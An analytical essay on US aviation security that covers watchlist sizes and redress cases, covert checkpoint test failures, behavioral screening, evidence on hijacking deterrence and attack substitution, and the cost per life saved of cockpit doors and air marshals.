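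The TSA checks passengers against the three lists before they reach the checkpoint. Under a program called Secure Flight, airlines send the agency each passenger's full name, date of birth and sex, and its computers compare them with the lists. The Congressional Research Service describes these lists as the part of the watchlist used for all flights to or from US airports. The agency then tells the airline whether it may issue an ordinary boarding pass, must mark the pass for an extra search, or must refuse to issue one. Until Secure Flight took over in 2009 and 2010, airlines did the matching themselves, often with little more than a name. As a result, airline staff stopped Senator Edward Kennedy several times in 2004 because his name resembled an alias on the list.

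Travelers who think the watchlist has affected them can complain to DHS TRIP, a Department of Homeland Security office. If the TSA has confused them with someone else, it can put them on a Cleared List and give them a number to enter when they book flights.

### Counting people and counting rows

According to the 9/11 Commission, the no-fly list had 12 people on it on September 11, 2001. The State Department had its own watchlist of about 60,000 people, but the FAA's longtime head of security told the Commission that he first heard of it in 2004. Two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, went onto the State Department's list in August 2001, and nobody gave their names to the FAA.

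The government merged its lists in 2003. Published figures since then measure different things, and writers often confuse them.

| Date | List | Size | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | No-fly list | 12 | People |
| December 2009 | No-fly list | About 3,400 | People |
| Early 2012 | No-fly list | About 21,000 | People |
| 2016 | No-fly list | About 81,000 | People |
| 2019 (copy exposed in 2023) | No-fly list | About 1.5 million | Rows, including aliases |
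| December 2003 | Whole watchlist | About 120,000 | People |
| 2017 | Whole watchlist | About 1.16 million | People |
| December 2023 | Whole watchlist | About 2 million | People |
| January 2025 | Whole watchlist | More than 1 million | People |

Senator Dianne Feinstein disclosed the 2016 figure, according to Gigafact, and said that fewer than 1,000 of the 81,000 were US citizens. The figure of 1.5 million comes from a file that a Swiss hacker, maia arson crimew, found in January 2023 on an unsecured server belonging to CommuteAir, a regional airline. Some news stories reported it as 1.5 million people, but the file had a separate row for each alias and spelling. The Russian arms dealer Viktor Bout alone had more than a dozen. If the list still had about 81,000 people in 2019, the file had an average of 18 or 19 rows per person. The number of people may have grown by then, but not to nearly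 1.5 million. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that has sued over the list, once made the same mistake with the whole watchlist, reporting an inspector general's count of records as "917,000 people".

The watchlist figures up to 2023 come from a CBS News investigation, *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people*. The lower figure for 2025 comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* discusses the board's report, in which the board counted about 6,000 Americans on the list. Part of the drop may be real, since the FBI had said it would remove older entries with too little identifying information, according to Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023). But CBS and the board may also have counted differently, and the Congressional Research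 Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* notes that the center does not publish a total that would settle it.

### The warning about the Detroit bomber

The no-fly list grew fastest after it failed to stop the underwear bomber, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab. In November 2009, five weeks before the attack, his father warned officials at the US embassy in Nigeria that his son had fallen in with extremists and might be in Yemen. The embassy reported this, and the National Counterterrorism Center entered the son in its TIDE database, which then listed about 550,000 people. Analysts did not think the report was enough to put him on the watchlist, so he was not on the no-fly list or the Selectee list. The State Department also misspelled his name when it checked whether he had a visa, so it did not find his valid one.

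Other American agencies had intelligence about talk in Yemen of an attack involving a Nigerian, but nobody connected it to the father's warning. The White House review concluded that the government's pieces of information, taken together, were enough to have kept him off the plane.

The government responded by loosening the criteria. One credible source could now be enough to put someone on the watchlist, and officials could put people on the no-fly list as a wider terrorist threat even if nothing connected them with aviation. Officials then searched their existing files for people who met the new standard. The no-fly list grew sixfold in a little over two years and almost 24-fold by 2016. In 2011 the TSA also began using the Expanded Selectee List to give extra searches to people on the main watchlist whose records included a full name and date of birth.

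These changes would very likely have caught Abdulmutallab, or at least had him searched. They did less to fix the failure to connect two pieces of information held by different agencies. A lower standard for listing people can even make such connections harder to spot, because analysts must look for the next important warning among many more names. The father's warning was unusually good evidence, and it got lost in a database of half a million names.

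### Cartels, deportations and Quiet Skies

Since 2025 the watchlist has expanded to cover drug cartels and gangs. After President Trump had them designated as terrorist organizations, the National Counterterrorism Center added more than 21,000 of their members and associates to its database within a month, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025). By the end of the year it had added more than 85,000, officials told Fox News. That is more people than were on the no-fly list in 2016, though most of them may not be on the no-fly list.

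In March 2025 the Terrorist Screening Center became the Threat Screening Center. Klippenstein, in *Secretive Watchlisting Center Executing NSPM-7*, quotes the official explanation that its work had "expanded beyond terrorism watchlisting" to other threats to national security. Keeping cartel members out of the country may be worthwhile, but it does little to make airliners safer. Colombia's Medellín cartel blew up an Avianca plane in 1989, killing 110 people, but no cartel is known to have bombed a US airliner. In July 2026, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee complained in *Failure to Protect* that the designations had "redefined terrorism" and overstretched counterterrorism staff.

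Secure Flight is now also used for immigration enforcement. In a 2026 letter, Ramirez, Tlaib and other members of Congress describe an agreement signed in May 2025 under which the TSA gives passengers' names and birth dates to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Reuters reported that the TSA had supplied records on more than 31,000 travelers by February 2026 and that ICE had arrested more than 800 people as a result. Ha Nguyen McNeill, then acting head of the TSA, had told Congress, "We don't send the information to ICE, we help ICE check against information." Government Executive (2026) reported that the TSA cites the 2008 Secure Flight rule as its authority. Congress and the public accepted the collection of every passenger's birth date as a defense against terrorism, and the TSA needed no new data to help with deportations.

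Quiet Skies, an air marshal program, tried to find dangerous passengers who were not on the watchlist. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended it in June 2025. The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program* reports that her department justified the decision by saying the program cost $200 million a year, had never stopped an attack and had been used to target political opponents.

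Senator Rand Paul, a Republican who investigated Quiet Skies, found that marshals had followed Tulsi Gabbard, a former congresswoman who later became director of national intelligence, on at least five domestic flights. He also found that 12 Americans had been put on a watchlist only for taking off a mask on a plane (Office of Sen. Rand Paul, *Chairman Paul Brings to Light Biden's Quiet Skies Weaponization*, 2025). Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said Noem was "lying" about the program's politicization (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics*, 2025).

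Quiet Skies stopped no attacks, but that is weak evidence that it failed, since there were so few attackers to find. Still, a program that follows people for years should produce some leads, and none appear in the public record. Ending it leaves the original problem of finding attackers who aren't on a list unsolved, because Secure Flight can match only people an agency has already listed.

### Why almost every match is harmless

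Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate system will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose American airports handle 900 million passengers a year, which is close to the recent total, and ten of them intend to attack their flight, which is far more than anyone has found. If the system flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one harmless passenger in 100,000, it will produce nine correct matches and about 9,000 false ones, so about one match in 1,000 will be an attacker. With one attacker a year, it would be about one in 10,000. For half the matches to be correct with ten attackers, the system could wrongly flag no more than one harmless passenger in 100 million.

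The government runs so many watchlist checks that some errors are certain. Screeners at airports and elsewhere ran more than 1.2 billion queries against the watchlist in fiscal year 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Terrorist Screening Database*. An error rate of one in a million would have produced about 1,200 false matches.

Secure Flight's use of birth dates has surely reduced cases of mistaken identity, but better data cannot help when the system correctly identifies a listed person who was never going to attack anything. The no-fly list had 81,000 people on it in 2016. If 100 of them would have attacked an airliner if they could, the list banned 809 harmless people for every attacker, even with perfect matching. If 1,000 would have, which seems very high, it still banned 80 harmless people for every attacker.

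Checking names can still be worthwhile. If each of those 9,000 false matches leads to a ten-minute search, the searches take 1,500 hours a year across the country, which is very little time for a good chance of stopping nine attackers. A ban that lasts for years is a much heavier burden and may make a person lose a job or prevent them from visiting a dying parent. The rarity of attackers is therefore a much stronger argument against banning people on thin evidence than against searching them.

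### Ibrahim, Latif and Fikre

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, tried to fly home from San Francisco in January 2005. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours because she was on the no-fly list. She was allowed to fly the next day, but the government revoked her visa, and she could not return to Stanford. It took her almost nine years to get to trial, and the government fought the case partly by claiming that the facts were state secrets. The trial revealed that an FBI agent had put her on the no-fly list by mistake. A form asked him to tick the lists she should be kept off, but he ticked the ones he meant her to be on and left the no-fly list blank. In January 2014 a federal judge, William Alsup, held that due process entitled her to have the mistake corrected everywhere it had spread, and ordered the government to tell her that she was no longer on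 the no-fly list.

*Latif v. Holder*, decided in June 2014, went further because it concerned the redress process itself. Thirteen U.S. citizens and permanent residents said the government had kept them off planes without telling them why. Judge Anna Brown held that this violated their right to due process. The government had to tell them whether they were on the list, give them the reasons it could safely disclose, and let them respond. That October it told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list. In 2015 it adopted a new process for citizens and permanent residents, which a federal appeals court found adequate for the remaining plaintiffs in 2019.

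In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the government had not ended a man's lawsuit by taking him off the no-fly list. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents in Sudan had offered to remove him if he would inform on members of his mosque in Oregon. The government removed him in 2016, while his case was under way, and later declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Court found this insufficient because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on the list if he did the same things again. The Court did not decide whether listing him had been lawful, but its ruling makes it harder for the government to avoid a decision by removing people who sue.

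The courts have been less sympathetic to people whose only complaint is extra searches. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that the wider watchlist did not violate the due process rights of a group of Americans who said it had caused them long delays and searches at airports and borders. Roughly speaking, the courts have drawn the constitutional line between searching people and banning them, and the arithmetic supports the same line.

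### What happens to complaints

GAO examined about 20,000 complaints that Americans sent to DHS TRIP between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 involved the watchlist, so most travelers who suspect they are on it are wrong. Many of the other complaints came from people whom the TSA had picked at random for a search.

Twenty-one of the 289 were cases of mistaken identity. The other 268 people were on the watchlist, and the government removed 88 of them and moved nine to a less restrictive part of the list, so more than a third of the listed people who complained got some relief. This is not the error rate for the whole list, because people with good grounds are more likely to complain, and some of the 88 may have belonged on it when an agency first nominated them. But it is high for entries that several officials had supposedly checked.

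The process created after *Latif* is slow. Only nine people used it in that period to ask why they were on the no-fly list. By the end, one had moved to a less restrictive list and the other eight were still waiting. The process is also open only to Americans, who make up a tiny share of the list.

### The case for secrecy

The government usually refuses to say whether a person is on the watchlist. It argues that a suspect who knows he is listed may change his behavior, destroy evidence or work out who informed on him. Officials also say they take care before listing anyone. Timothy Healy, who used to run the screening center, said each nomination gets three or four reviews, according to The Cipher Brief's *How the Terrorist Watchlist Works*. They defend a broad list by arguing that leaving out one Abdulmutallab could lead to hundreds of deaths, while listing a harmless person does far less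 harm.

Critics answer that the reviewers all work from the same file and never hear from the person it concerns, so a second official has no more reason than the first to doubt a false statement in it. Ibrahim's case is the clearest example, because a clerical mistake put her on the list and she could have cleared it up in one conversation. National security officials admitted to CBS that some people on the watchlist probably should not be there, but said they lacked the staff to audit every file regularly. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat* criticized the "opaque processes" by which agencies list American citizens. An independent watchdog could make up for some of this secrecy, but Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported that the oversight board had only one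 member by April 2026.

The case for secrecy is good when the police are watching someone who does not know it. In 2006, British officers would have lost their evidence if Ali had learned that they were following him. The case is much weaker for the no-fly list, because a listed person who tries to fly finds out when the airline turns him away. The U.S. government has also been confirming the status of some Americans since 2015, so it can hardly argue that doing so is always dangerous. Withholding the reasons for a listing is easier to defend than withholding that someone is listed, since the reasons may help identify an informant.

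### Known suspects and new recruits

An official told Fox News that today's watchlisting would have kept the September 11 hijackers out of the country. That is plausible for al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar, whose names the government already had. Stopping them might have exposed the other 17, but the government had not listed any of those men, who included all the hijackers on the other three planes. Richard Reid was not on a list either when he boarded, although French police had questioned him the day before. The printer-cartridge bombers did not need to board a plane because they sent their bombs as cargo.

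Even so, the list compares well with the rules on objects. It could have stopped Abdulmutallab wherever he had hidden the bomb, and the liquid plotters too, if Britain had shared their names. But the list only ensures that airlines act on what others have found, so it would have depended on a warning from Abdulmutallab's father in the first case and on police surveillance in the second.

Officials can also prepare for the last attacker instead of the last weapon. In January 2010, days after the Detroit attempt, the TSA ordered extra searches for everyone flying to the United States from or through 14 countries, or on a passport from one of them. The list included Nigeria, Abdulmutallab's country. The rule would have missed Reid, who was British and flew from Paris. The government replaced it three months later with searches based on more specific intelligence, such as a partial name or a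 travel pattern.

A terrorist group can respond to any such list by choosing someone who is not on it. It can find out which members are not listed by sending them on ordinary trips and seeing whom the airline turns away or the officers search. Random searches make the results harder to interpret, since officers may also search someone who is not listed, but airlines never refuse boarding at random. Atta and his fellow pilots took practice flights before September 11 to study the crews and the cockpit doors, and they also learned from those flights that nobody was stopping them.

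## Does screening stop attackers or divert them?

An attacker who is on no agency's list still has to get past the checkpoint. In *Frustrated Travelers*, John Roth, then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told the Senate that intelligence agencies had either not known about or misjudged most of the people who commit terrorist attacks, so there was "no easy substitute for the checkpoint" (Roth, 2016). A year earlier, his own testers had reportedly beaten the checkpoint almost every time.

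Screening can protect a flight by finding the weapon or by deterring the attacker. If a deterred attacker chooses another target, the passengers are safer but other people may not be. The evidence on finding weapons comes mostly from covert tests since 2004, while the best evidence on whether attackers are deterred or switch targets comes from the 1970s and 1980s.

### The covert tests of 2015 and 2017

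Fishel, Thomas and colleagues reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (ABC News, 2015) that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. In one test, an investigator set off a metal detector, but the officer who patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

The figure of 67 came from unnamed officials who had heard the results. The official figures are secret, and Roth could describe the results to the Senate only as "troubling and disappointing". He said the tests examined the software that marks suspicious spots on a body scanner's outline of a passenger, and how well officers dealt with possible threats. By June 2016 the TSA had drawn up 22 major corrective actions. Of these, 21 were still open, but Roth was satisfied with the agency's response.

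The inspector general tested the checkpoints again in 2017. The public summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), attributed failures to the screeners' performance, the equipment and the procedures, but gave no failure rate. A source familiar with the secret report told ABC News that screening had failed more than half the time, and answered "You are in the ballpark" when asked whether the rate was 80 percent (Kerley and Cook, 2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*).

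That figure is much vaguer than 67 out of 70, and news stories that give the 2017 failure rate as 80 percent overstate its precision. The source also said the results were better than in 2015. If both leaks are right, the checkpoints went from catching about one tester in 23 to about one in five. But the public does not know how many tests the investigators ran in 2017, or whether they were as hard as the earlier ones.

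The problem extended to checked baggage. In 2014 the inspector general reported on covert tests of baggage screening. Fishel and colleagues wrote that the TSA had spent $540 million on baggage screening equipment and $11 million on training since a 2009 review, without noticeable improvement.

### Why testers do better than most attackers

The 70 tests were not a random sample of real attacks. If they had been, the true failure rate would very probably have been between 88 and 99 percent. In 2013, two years before the leak, John Pistole, then head of the TSA, described the agency's own testers to Congress as "super terrorists" who knew its procedures exactly. He said they could hide things in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could manage. The TSA also wrote that year that its testers often made the tests as difficult as possible.

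Covert testing is a sensible way to look for weaknesses but a poor way to estimate how an ordinary attacker would do. A tester can choose the hiding place that officers are most likely to miss. He does not have to build a bomb that still works after he flattens it and tapes it to his body. He also has less reason to be nervous, because he faces no punishment if an officer catches him. And he skips the earlier stages of a plot, in which a real attacker may buy chemicals, recruit helpers or worry his family.

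Suppose one attacker in five is as good as the testers and gets through 95 percent of the time, while the other four get through half the time. The checkpoint would then miss 59 percent of attackers. These numbers are invented, but they show how a checkpoint that fails 95 percent of tests could miss a much smaller share of real attackers.

Pistole's defense is limited because the most dangerous groups try to learn what the testers already know. The September 11 pilots took practice flights, and the 2006 plotters designed their explosive to get past the equipment of the time. Not every test required inside knowledge, either. Anyone could think of taping something to their back, and in that test the metal detector had already alerted the officers.

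### The TSA's tests of itself

The TSA runs far more covert tests than the inspector general does. In 2019 GAO published an audit of the TSA's tests, based partly on watching 26 of them at five airports. Two TSA offices ran the tests. Inspection looked for weaknesses anywhere in the screening system and used the agency's risk assessments to help choose its tests. Security Operations checked whether officers followed procedure, and its staff chose what to test largely on their own judgment.

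Security Operations had tried to check its results by having airport staff and headquarters staff run the same tests. GAO compared the detection rates for about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018, and concluded that Security Operations could not ensure the quality of its results. In 2016, GAO had found that detection rates from an earlier testing program were unreliable. The rates are secret. These findings are a good reason to ask who ran the 1,000 covert tests the department cited in defense of its shoe policy.

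The TSA was also slow to act on the better tests. Since 2015 Inspection had submitted nine security weaknesses to a new process for fixing them, and by September 2018 the TSA had not formally resolved any. The process had no deadlines, and officials sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office should start work. The TSA could have partly fixed some of the weaknesses by then, so the audit does not rule out improvement. The TSA accepted all nine of the auditors' recommendations.

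### Watching passengers' behavior

The TSA also tried to identify dangerous passengers by their behavior. In fiscal year 2007 it began deploying a program called SPOT, in which officers watched passengers for signs such as fear and nervousness and referred some for further checks. If it had worked, it would have been method-neutral, because a bomber may look frightened wherever he has hidden the bomb. According to GAO, the TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT by late 2013.

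GAO reviewed four meta-analyses that pooled the results of more than 400 studies over 60 years, and concluded that people who try to spot deception from behavior do "the same as or slightly better than chance". Techdirt's *TSA's $1 Billion 'Behavioral Detection' Program Only Slightly More Accurate Than A Coin Flip* (2013) puts their accuracy at 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It also quotes a 2008 review for the Department of Defense, which found no scientific evidence that behavioral signs could reveal a person's intentions.

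These studies tested volunteers who lied in experiments, not terrorists carrying bombs, so they do not prove that officers could never recognize a terrorist. But the TSA had no good evidence that they could. The department's own 2011 study of the program had flaws that limited its usefulness, and GAO found that officers' rates of referring passengers varied enough to raise doubts about how they were using the signs. GAO recommended that the TSA limit the program's funding.

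### The fall in hijackings in 1973

Defenders of screening say it deters attackers, an effect that covert tests cannot measure. They cite January 1973, when American airlines began to search every passenger and hijackings of US carriers fell from 26 in a year to two. According to Rahmanan, Jeffrey Price argues that even the primitive checkpoints of that era deterred attackers.

By the middle of 1973, TIME reported that no domestic airliner had been hijacked in five months, compared with twelve in the same period of 1972. The checkpoints grew out of the work of an FAA task force formed in February 1969, which combined a metal detector with a behavioral profile of likely hijackers (Reighard and Dailey, *Task force deterrence of air piracy*, 1978). Until 1973 the airlines used the profile to decide whom to search, so a hijacker who did not fit it might board without being searched.

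The best-known estimate of screening's effect comes from *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978), by William Landes, an economist at the University of Chicago. Landes assumed that hijackers weigh the likely rewards against the risks. He compared the number of hijackings in each quarter with hijackers' chances of arrest and prison and the length of their sentences. He derived a formula from the figures through 1972 and used it to predict how many hijackings there would have been from 1973 to the autumn of 1976 without compulsory screening and with no further rise in the chance of arrest.

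Landes's formula predicted 41 to 60 more hijackings than the 11 that took place. (His summary gives the upper figure as 67, but his totals and cost figures fit 60.) The higher chance of arrest once a hijacking had begun explained a little under half of the reduction, and he attributed the rest mainly to screening. Not counting passengers' time, the program's net cost was $194 million, or between $3.2 million and $9.3 million in 1974 dollars for each hijacking it deterred. Landes considered screening highly effective but called its costs "enormous".

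Such a forecast needs caution because it assumes that whatever drove hijackers between 1961 and 1972 would have persisted. Those years included a surge, with 124 hijackings between 1968 and 1972 after only eight in the previous seven years.

### Cuba, ransom and fashion

In February 1973 the United States and Cuba also agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial, which closed off what had been their favorite destination. But Landes found that the share of hijackers trying to reach Cuba had already dropped from 96 percent in 1969 to 25 percent in 1972, partly because Americans had learned how Cuba treated hijackers. The agreement can therefore explain only a modest part of the fall in hijackings.

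By 1972 many hijackers wanted money instead. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper had parachuted from an airliner with $200,000, and nobody ever found him. Seventeen people imitated him, and all failed. Landes thought these failures had discouraged further attempts by the end of 1972, before universal screening began. A change to the planes they used then made the rear doors impossible to open in flight. This blocked only one method, but it was effective against the parachutists because they needed that door.

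The end of a worldwide fad does not by itself explain the fall in hijackings well. Landes tested this explanation using hijackings in other countries, which should have risen and fallen with the fad. Allowing for them reduced his estimate of the hijackings prevented, but only to between 41 and 50. The chance of arrest in the United States also had no clear effect on hijackings elsewhere, as one would expect if it was deterring American hijackers. The test is imperfect because other countries were tightening their own security at about the same time.

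### Terrorists and other hijackers

The criminologists Dugan, LaFree and Piquero published the main later reanalysis, *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, in 2005. They collected 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide from 1931 to 2003 and analyzed 826 of them in detail, all before 1986. They estimated how the rate of new attempts changed after each security measure, allowing for the year and for recent successes.

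Metal detectors, the agreement with Cuba, and a requirement for police at every checkpoint all took effect within about a month in early 1973, so Dugan and colleagues could not separate their effects. After all three were in place, the rate of new hijackings from American airports was about 80 percent lower than their model would otherwise have predicted. A January 1972 order for tighter screening, which let airlines choose among several methods, had produced no such drop. The researchers suggest that would-be hijackers noticed the metal detectors more than the earlier methods.

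Part of the fall may reflect how hijackings were counted. The official data include only hijackers who got past the checkpoint, so they would omit a man arrested at the metal detector with a gun. Such an arrest is still a success for screening, but through detection rather than deterrence. Hijackings also rose again for a time, with 20 from American airports in 1980 and 21 in 1983, although the metal detectors were still there.

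The harder problem with applying the evidence from 1973 to modern terrorism is that few of the hijackers were terrorists. Terrorists carried out only five of the 267 hijackings from American airports in one of the study's analyses. Most of the other hijackers wanted transport or a ransom. Someone who wants to fly to Havana gains nothing by bombing a train, so he will probably give up when the airport becomes too risky.

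The study concluded that the 1973 measures had reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but not by terrorists, though its estimates are less clear. Worldwide, the measures were associated with a fall of about 63 percent in the rate of non-terrorist hijackings and almost half in the rate of terrorist ones. The second figure was not statistically significant because the sample contained only 123 terrorist hijackings, and the true effect could have been anything from a fall of about three quarters to a small rise. The difference between the two groups was not significant either, as the study acknowledged. The safest reading is that screening deterred ordinary hijackers and that nobody knows how much it deterred terrorists.

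Screening can also prevent more attacks than it blocks. Dugan and colleagues found that a run of successful hijackings led to more attempts, while failed ones did not. They cite an earlier study by Holden, which estimated that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States between 1968 and 1972 inspired two more attempts on average. Stopping one hijacker early may therefore have kept others from trying.

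### From hijackings to kidnappings

Terrorists usually have more options than a hijacker who wants to go to Cuba. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased other kinds of hostage-taking. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* quotes Walter Enders, who compared terrorist groups to businesses with limited resources: when one type of attack requires more resources, they do more of another.

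Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this more fully. They took quarterly counts of each type of transnational terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988 and used vector autoregression to estimate how the types moved together. This method models the number of kidnappings in one quarter, for example, as depending on recent numbers of kidnappings, hijackings, assassinations and other attacks. Enders and Sandler then added a variable for each of six policies to test whether the level of each type of attack shifted when the policy began. Studying hijackings alone could have shown that metal detectors reduced them, but not whether terrorists had switched to other types of attack.

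When one type of attack became harder, terrorists often switched to another, but not always. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, while kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which terrorists barricaded themselves in with hostages rose. Fortifying embassies similarly reduced sieges but increased assassinations in the long run. Some types of attack also rose and fell together, so making one harder could reduce another as well.

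The main weakness of this method is that it shows when attacks changed more reliably than why. If kidnapping was spreading in the 1970s for other reasons, the estimated effect of metal detectors could include part of that increase. Counts of attacks cannot show whether the people who took up kidnapping were the same people who had given up hijacking. Better evidence would come from following particular groups and recording what each planned before and after the checkpoints changed.

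*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) is a Campbell review, a type of survey that searches the research systematically and sets minimum standards for what it includes. Among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, the reviewers found only seven that evaluated a counterterrorism program with at least moderate rigor.

Five of these dealt with airport screening. Across the five, tighter airport security was associated with about six fewer hijackings in each period and almost seven more attacks of other kinds, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to research. The reviewers found no significant change in attacks overall.

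Those averages are too uncertain to establish what they literally imply, that screening diverted every hijacker and prevented nothing. Several of the five studies also share authors and data, so their results are not independent. The studies count an assassination and the hijacking of a full airliner as one attack each, but a switch from one kind of attack to another can change how many people are harmed. A switch from hijackings to kidnappings may well save lives on balance, but other switches can do the opposite. According to the US National Science Foundation's account of Todd Sandler's research, terrorists who attacked people instead of buildings may have carried out fewer attacks but caused greater human harm.

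### How attackers adapt

Statistics on types of attack miss much of the adaptation, because a bomber who hides explosives in his underwear instead of his shoe is still counted as bombing an airplane. RAND's *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007) examined how terrorist groups, including the Provisional Irish Republican Army, responded to the technology used against them. It lists four responses: changing how they operate, changing their own technology, avoiding the defense, and attacking it.

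The plots against airliners fit the first three quite well. Al-Shabaab used an airport worker, the liquid plotters changed their explosive, and the printer-cartridge bombers avoided passenger screening. None of the plots attacked the screening system itself, though attackers could do that without violence. American City & County's *Designing systems to guard against terrorism* reports the RAND researchers' warning that terrorists could deliberately set off false alarms to cause chaos. A more sensitive scanner would make that easier, especially if each alarm emptied a terminal.

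Some of these responses are slower or riskier for the attacker than others. A group with a good chemist may change a recipe in weeks, while finding a willing airport worker means trusting a stranger who could go to the police. A measure that forces a group into a slower or riskier plan therefore helps even if the group does not give up. The RAND researchers recommended combining technology with human intelligence, which is most useful while the attackers are still looking for their next method.

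### How much protection is left after switching

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, puts detection, deterrence and switching together:

Net reduction = share of attacks using the method × share blocked × (1 − share that switch and succeed)

Suppose 100 attacks would succeed without a screening measure. Forty of them use the method it targets, and it blocks 90 percent of those, or 36. But 75 percent of the blocked attackers, or 27, succeed by another method. The measure therefore reduces successful attacks by 9 percent, although anyone who counted only attacks by the targeted method would see a 90 percent reduction.

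Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Case | Share using the method | Share blocked | Share that switch and succeed | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 90% | 75% | 9% |
| Perfect blocking | 40% | 100% | 75% | 10% |
| Half as much blocking | 40% | 45% | 75% | 4.5% |
| Less successful switching | 40% | 90% | 25% | 27% |
| A rare method | 5% | 90% | 75% | 1.1% |

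Once a checkpoint blocks most attacks of one kind, improving it further adds very little security, while making the attackers' second choice harder adds much more. This is why Schneier prefers intelligence work, and it is also the reason for using machines that look for explosives anywhere in a bag.

The share blocked must include both the attackers officers catch and those who give up the method because they fear the checkpoint. If officers caught 5 percent of attackers and the checkpoint deterred nobody, the net reduction in the first case would be 0.5 percent. If the checkpoint instead deterred 80 percent of attackers and officers caught 5 percent of the rest, it would block 81 percent, and the net reduction would be about 8 percent. A checkpoint that does terribly in covert tests can therefore still be useful, as long as attackers do not know or believe the results, but ABC News made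 such results public in 2015.

The formula treats all attacks as equally deadly. Suppose each blocked attack would have killed 200 people and each replacement kills 50. The 36 blocked attacks would have killed 7,200 people and the 27 replacements kill 1,350, so the measure saves 5,850 lives, over three times as many as if the replacements were just as deadly. If each replacement killed a third more people than a blocked attack would have, the measure would save no lives overall. The formula also leaves out imitation, which would make early prevention more valuable.

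Covert tests could supply part of the second number, if the testers were about as skilled as ordinary attackers. The third is much harder to measure. It was probably close to zero for hijackers who wanted a ride to Cuba. For terrorists in the 1970s and 1980s, the averages in the Campbell review imply that it was around 100 percent, with a wide margin of error. According to CrimeSolutions, the review found no recent evaluations of the measures that airports introduced after 2001, so studies of their cost per life saved have to assume how much the measures reduce the risk.

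## What the measures cost per life saved

Airport security competes for money with smoke alarms, crash barriers and vaccines, which also save lives. The best-known comparisons of its costs and benefits come from Mark Stewart, an engineer at the University of Newcastle in Australia, and John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University. Nobody has measured how much each security measure reduces the risk of an attack, so Stewart and Mueller had to estimate it. Some of their conclusions hold under almost any plausible estimate, but others change if one doubles or halves a single number.

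### Cockpit doors and air marshals

They began with two measures against a repeat of September 11. In 2008 Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, used this formula:

Cost per life saved = yearly cost ÷ (risk reduction × yearly deaths without the measure)

They assumed that without the security added since 2001, terrorists would repeat September 11 once every ten years, killing about 3,000 people each time, or 300 a year on average. This assumption favored the security measures, since hijackers had killed nobody within the United States in the years just before 2001.

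Reinforced doors cost about $40 million a year, including the extra fuel to carry them. Stewart and Mueller credited them with reducing the risk by 16.67 percent, which saves 50 of the 300 lives, at $800,000 each. Marshals cost about $900 million a year, including the income airlines lose on the seats marshals occupy. Their estimate for marshals is a 1.67 percent reduction in risk, which saves five lives a year, at $180 million each.

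The costs came mostly from budgets and industry figures, but the risk reductions were guesses. Stewart and Mueller assumed that police work, checkpoints and all other measures before boarding would stop half of all attempts to repeat September 11. They assumed that the other half would fail on board, and divided the credit equally among the doors, the marshals, and resistance by passengers and crew, giving each 16.67 percent. They then cut the marshals' share to a tenth of that, because they put the chance of marshals being on a hijacked flight at 10 percent. Poole, writing in the World Customs Journal, described the even split between measures before boarding and on board as a starting assumption.

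No data support dividing the credit equally. Any division between the door and the crew is partly arbitrary, because a strong door works only if the pilots refuse to open it.

Stewart and Mueller therefore tested other assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost per life saved, doors | Cost per life saved, marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $800,000 | $180 million |
| Security before boarding stops 80% of attempts instead of 50% | $2 million | $450 million |
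| Passengers and crew do not resist | $533,000 | $120 million |
| Security before boarding stops nobody | $400,000 | $90 million |

Even if air marshals were the only security measure that worked, and stopped every hijacking on their flights, they would cost $30 million per life saved. The cockpit doors would cost less than $10 million per life saved if they reduced the risk by at least 1.33 percent.

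The assumed number of deaths matters just as much. If terrorists would repeat September 11 once a century instead of once a decade, the cost per life saved rises tenfold for both measures, to $8 million for the doors and $1.8 billion for the marshals. The doors still look reasonable, but by a much smaller margin.

### The value of a statistical life

American agencies judge figures like these against the value of a statistical life, the amount a government is willing to spend to prevent one expected death. They base it on what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

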